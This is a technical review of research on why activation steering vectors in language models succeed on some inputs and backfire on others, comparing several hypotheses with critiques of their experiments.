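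A steering vector can work on some inputs and not on others partly because it pushes the model towards a particular answer label. If the log odds of "A" over "B" were linear in the activation, with readout w, adding αv would change them by α(w·v) on every question. A constant push towards "A" would count as a success when "A" was the desired answer and as a failure when "B" was. Tan and colleagues found biases towards a letter, or towards "Yes" or "No", which explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. They had already randomized which letter marked the desired answer, so balancing the data was not enough to prevent these biases.

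Datasets that steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other (rank correlation 0.77), so how well steering works seems to depend more on the behaviours and the data than on the particular model.

### Predicting success before steering

Researchers first looked for predictors of failure in the activations used to compute the vector. Braun measured the cosine between each contrastive pair's activation difference and the average difference, across 36 datasets. Steering had larger effects and backfired less often where the cosines were high, and where activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well.

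Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was

separation = ‖v‖² / (variance within texts with the concept + variance within texts without it)

where each variance is a total over all dimensions. Its correlation with a dataset's average steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. To find out why, they built artificial activations from a known concept direction and random amounts of other features. Separation closely tracked the cosine between v and the true direction (rank correlation 0.91), but had no relation to how much the features' directions overlapped.

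In that artificial data, the other features did not co-occur with the concept. When they do, a vector that mixes in another feature can score higher than one that contains only the concept. In the review example from the discussion of contrastive steering, if politeness is equally common among positive and negative reviews, v = a₁ and the separation is 1/0.5 = 2. In the unbalanced collection, v = a₁ + 0.8a₂ and the separation is 2.6/0.18 = 14.4, about seven times higher, because politeness also helps to separate the two sets.

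*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the model's output layer instead. It applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's activations to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. For 24 families of simple facts, the accuracy of these early answers predicted how well steering worked (rank correlation 0.86–0.91 across five models). Steering worked well for continents but hardly at all for odd versus even numbers. It also works better for some broad behaviours than for others. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched prompting on personality traits (90.8 versus 87.9) but did much worse at imitating public figures (51.4 versus 88.7).

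Steering may not need a clean direction, however. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, built vectors that discourage a model from calling tools such as a code interpreter. On maths problems, adding the vector cut Llama 3.1 8B's average number of tool calls from 1.93 to 0.35, and removing the vector's component from the activations raised it to 2.25. Yet at the steps where models called tools, the activations' cosines with the vector were widely spread and formed two clusters. If tool use were represented by a single direction, those activations would all be expected to point away from the vector.

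All these measures describe a dataset or a layer. They don't identify the individual questions on which steering will backfire.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that such failures are partly unpredictable. They keep the assumption that concepts are directions but allow the directions to overlap. For a given input, let r be its activation and r_c the activation of a fluent output that expresses the target concept. The ideal steering vector for that input is the difference

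v_d = r_c − r = Σᵢ αᵢaᵢ

where αᵢ is the amount by which concept i changes. This vector is the **central axis** of the cylinder. Each term αᵢaᵢ has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it.

Suppose that the target is positive sentiment, and that for one particular complaint the natural rewrite also becomes more polite. Then v_d = a₁ + a₂ = (1.6, 0.8), and the two terms split as follows:

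a₁ = (0.8, 0.4) + (0.2, −0.4)

a₂ = (0.8, 0.4) + (−0.2, 0.4)

The parts perpendicular to v_d cancel because the vectors add up to v_d, which has no component perpendicular to itself. Gao and colleagues describe this as a balance that keeps the output coherent, but it is an algebraic identity that holds for any vectors with that sum, even random ones, so it is no evidence for the hypothesis.

The **normal plane** summarises the perpendicular parts in two dimensions. One direction comes from the target concept, and the other is the main direction of variation among the remaining concepts. A real steering vector is an average over many texts, so it usually deviates from any one input's axis, and part of that deviation lies in this plane. If the deviation contains more of the target than of all other concepts combined, it falls in a **sensitive sector**, where steering works readily. Elsewhere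 in the plane, other concepts delay or suppress the target. In the example, the plane reduces to a line. A deviation towards (0.2, −0.4) favours sentiment, and a deviation in the opposite direction favours politeness.

v and v_d determine the size of the deviation but not its sector, because under superposition many combinations of concepts can produce the same v_d. For instance, when the model also stored formality, the difference (0, 1) could mean either more formality or more politeness with less sentiment. Gao and colleagues prove that no rule based only on v and v_d can always identify the sector.

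That theorem does not show that steering is unpredictable. A researcher also has the activation r, and r + αv determines everything the later layers compute at that position. The outcome for each input is therefore fixed, even if the two vectors in the theorem are not enough to predict it.

### Tests on 100 concepts

Gao and colleagues steered Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat, at two layers each, towards 100 AxBench concepts covering text, code and maths. A larger Llama model classified each output as normal, expressing the concept or corrupted. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 94% of a sample.

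In the first test, they gradually shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each input's axis. It then took higher steering strengths both to make the concept appear and to make the output break down. This fits the hypothesis, but shrinking part of a vector also shortens the whole vector, which would be expected to have both effects. Comparing vectors of equal length would separate the two explanations.

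The second test related steerability to the angle θ between the steering vector and the axis, using the formula

steerability ∝ ‖v_d‖^(m+n) · sin^m θ · cos^n θ, with m and n above 0

As the hypothesis predicts, the best correlation had a single peak as the sum of the exponents varied. But the formula gives zero when θ = 0, so a vector exactly along the axis would have no effect. This contradicts the hypothesis, under which the axis is the ideal direction and a push along it is enough.

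In the third test, which concerned the sectors, Gao and colleagues took pairs of inputs with the same target concept and compared the cosine between their difference vectors with the gap between the strengths at which the concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.034, and 0.019 at one layer of the larger Qwen2.5 14B. Neither was statistically significant. Similar difference vectors therefore do not imply similar responses to steering, but many things could produce this result, including noisy measurements of when a concept first appears.

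They also mapped the cylinder directly in Gemma. For each input, they optimized 20 vectors of increasing length to produce a target text, then took the three main directions of variation among them as the axis and the plane. These directions captured 95% of the vectors' variation, largely because all 20 started as scaled copies of v_d.

| Change in average loss | Optimized directions | Random directions |
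|---|---|---|
| Along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Around the plane | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The loss measures how far the model is from producing the target text instead of its original answer. The angle within the plane had about a twelfth as much effect as the position along the axis. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because they rarely affect any particular output much. The experiments thus support the modest claim that an input's response depends on where the vector deviates from its axis, but they give little reason to prefer a cylinder to other shapes.

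### Steering towards the answer the model already prefers

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that steering results vary across inputs because of a property researchers can measure before steering. They define an answer's basin as all the continuations that lead to it, and its mass as the total probability of those continuations. On their account, supposed directions for correctness or safety mostly reflect how much mass the model gives an answer, so adding such a vector should favor whichever answer the model already prefers.

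One test of this used Gemma 3 4B and two sets of questions, BBQ on social bias and SafetyBench on safety. The steering vector was the average activation for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. Steering raised the correct answer's log probability more than the wrong one's when the model had initially preferred the correct answer, but the same vector raised the wrong answer's more when the model had initially preferred that.

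The vector depends on the questions used to build it. Yu and colleagues used only questions where the model preferred the correct answer, so the correct answer was always the preferred one. If t is the direction for correctness and p the direction for preference, the difference in means is t + p. Questions where the model prefers the wrong answer would give t − p. When they built the vector from such questions, it pointed almost the opposite way in a two-dimensional projection, in both models they tested.

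If the two vectors are nearly opposite, p must be much longer than t. With p three times as long as t and orthogonal to it, the cosine between t + p and t − p would be −0.8. But the projection may exaggerate the reversal, because it keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and the two sets differ mainly along p. The two vectors sum to 2t, so adding them would show whether a direction for correctness remains.

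Yu and colleagues found similar evidence with a probe trained on Qwen2.5 7B using only wrong answers, ranked by the probability the model assigned them. The probe picked the correct answer to 78% of questions in a science test, compared with 50% for choosing the answer whose words had the highest average log probability. A probe for preference can be mistaken for a probe for correctness because the model usually prefers correct answers.

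Preference probably doesn't explain everything, though. Using maths problems that a small Qwen model solved step by step, Yu and colleagues trained one probe on problems where the correct answer was the most common and another on problems where it was the rarest. The first picked a correct solution for 78.7% of the test questions and the second for 70.7%. A probe that had learned only to favour rare answers should have done badly on problems the model usually gets right, so the second probe had presumably also learned something about correctness.

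These results suggest that the names "truth vector" and "safety vector" can be misleading. A vector that strengthens the model's existing preferences will seem to make it more truthful on any test where it is mostly right, but will reinforce its wrong answers on the questions that need steering. A monitor built on the same direction could also approve a confident mistake. However, the steering evidence comes from one small model and questions with listed answers, so it does not show that every such vector behaves this way.

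### Angle and length

Even with a perfect direction, the same steering strength affects some tokens more than others. Suppose two activations are orthogonal to the steering vector and have lengths 10 and 20. Adding a steering vector of length 10 turns the first by 45 degrees and the second by only about 27. In most language models, each later layer rescales activations to a standard length before using them, so the effect depends mostly on the angle.

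Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied the direction and length of activations separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Probes trained on activations scaled to length 1 scored within a percentage point of probes trained on the original activations. Probes that saw only the length scored 45–58%, close to guessing. For these concepts, the information is almost entirely in the direction.

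Length had more influence on fluency. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every activation to a chosen cosine with the concept direction, then varied the activation's length. The table shows perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, as a multiple of its value without steering.

| Cosine with the concept direction | Original length | 20% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
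| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 152 | 84 |

Changing the length moved the target concept's scores by at most 2.5 points. The extra length helped most at a cosine of 0.7, where the model was badly damaged with or without it and the concept scores were lower than at 0.5. It made little difference at gentler settings.

Differences in activation length can explain why steering is weaker on some inputs, but not why it has the opposite of the intended effect on others. Adding a positive multiple of a vector always turns the activation towards that vector, however long the activation is.

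### Telling the accounts apart

| Account | What decides the effect on one input | When steering backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly estimated vector | How well the average direction suits that input | Less often with cleaner data |
| Cylindrical hypothesis | The sector into which the vector's deviation falls | When other concepts dominate the deviation |
| Answer-Basin hypothesis | The model's initial preference | When the model prefers the undesired answer |
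| Angle and length | How far the vector turns the activation | Not explained |

The accounts are compatible, and each could explain some of the variation. To measure how much each explains, researchers could start with a set of multiple-choice questions, half of which the model gets right. They would compute one vector from the whole set and another from only the questions the model gets right, then scale both to the same length. They would then test each vector on new questions, rotating the model's activations by a fixed angle so that differences in activation length could not affect the results, and repeat each test with several wordings of the question.

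If the balanced vector helped correct answers in both halves, the reversal that Yu and colleagues found would be due to contaminated source data. If it still helped whichever answer the model preferred, that would strongly support the Answer-Basin account. The cylindrical hypothesis would matter for any backfiring that recurs across wordings and that the model's preference does not predict. Researchers could locate the sensitive sector using one wording, then rotate the vector's off-axis component into that sector for another wording, keeping the vector's length and its component along the axis unchanged. If the hypothesis is right, this would turn failures into successes, but using a sector taken from an unrelated question would not.
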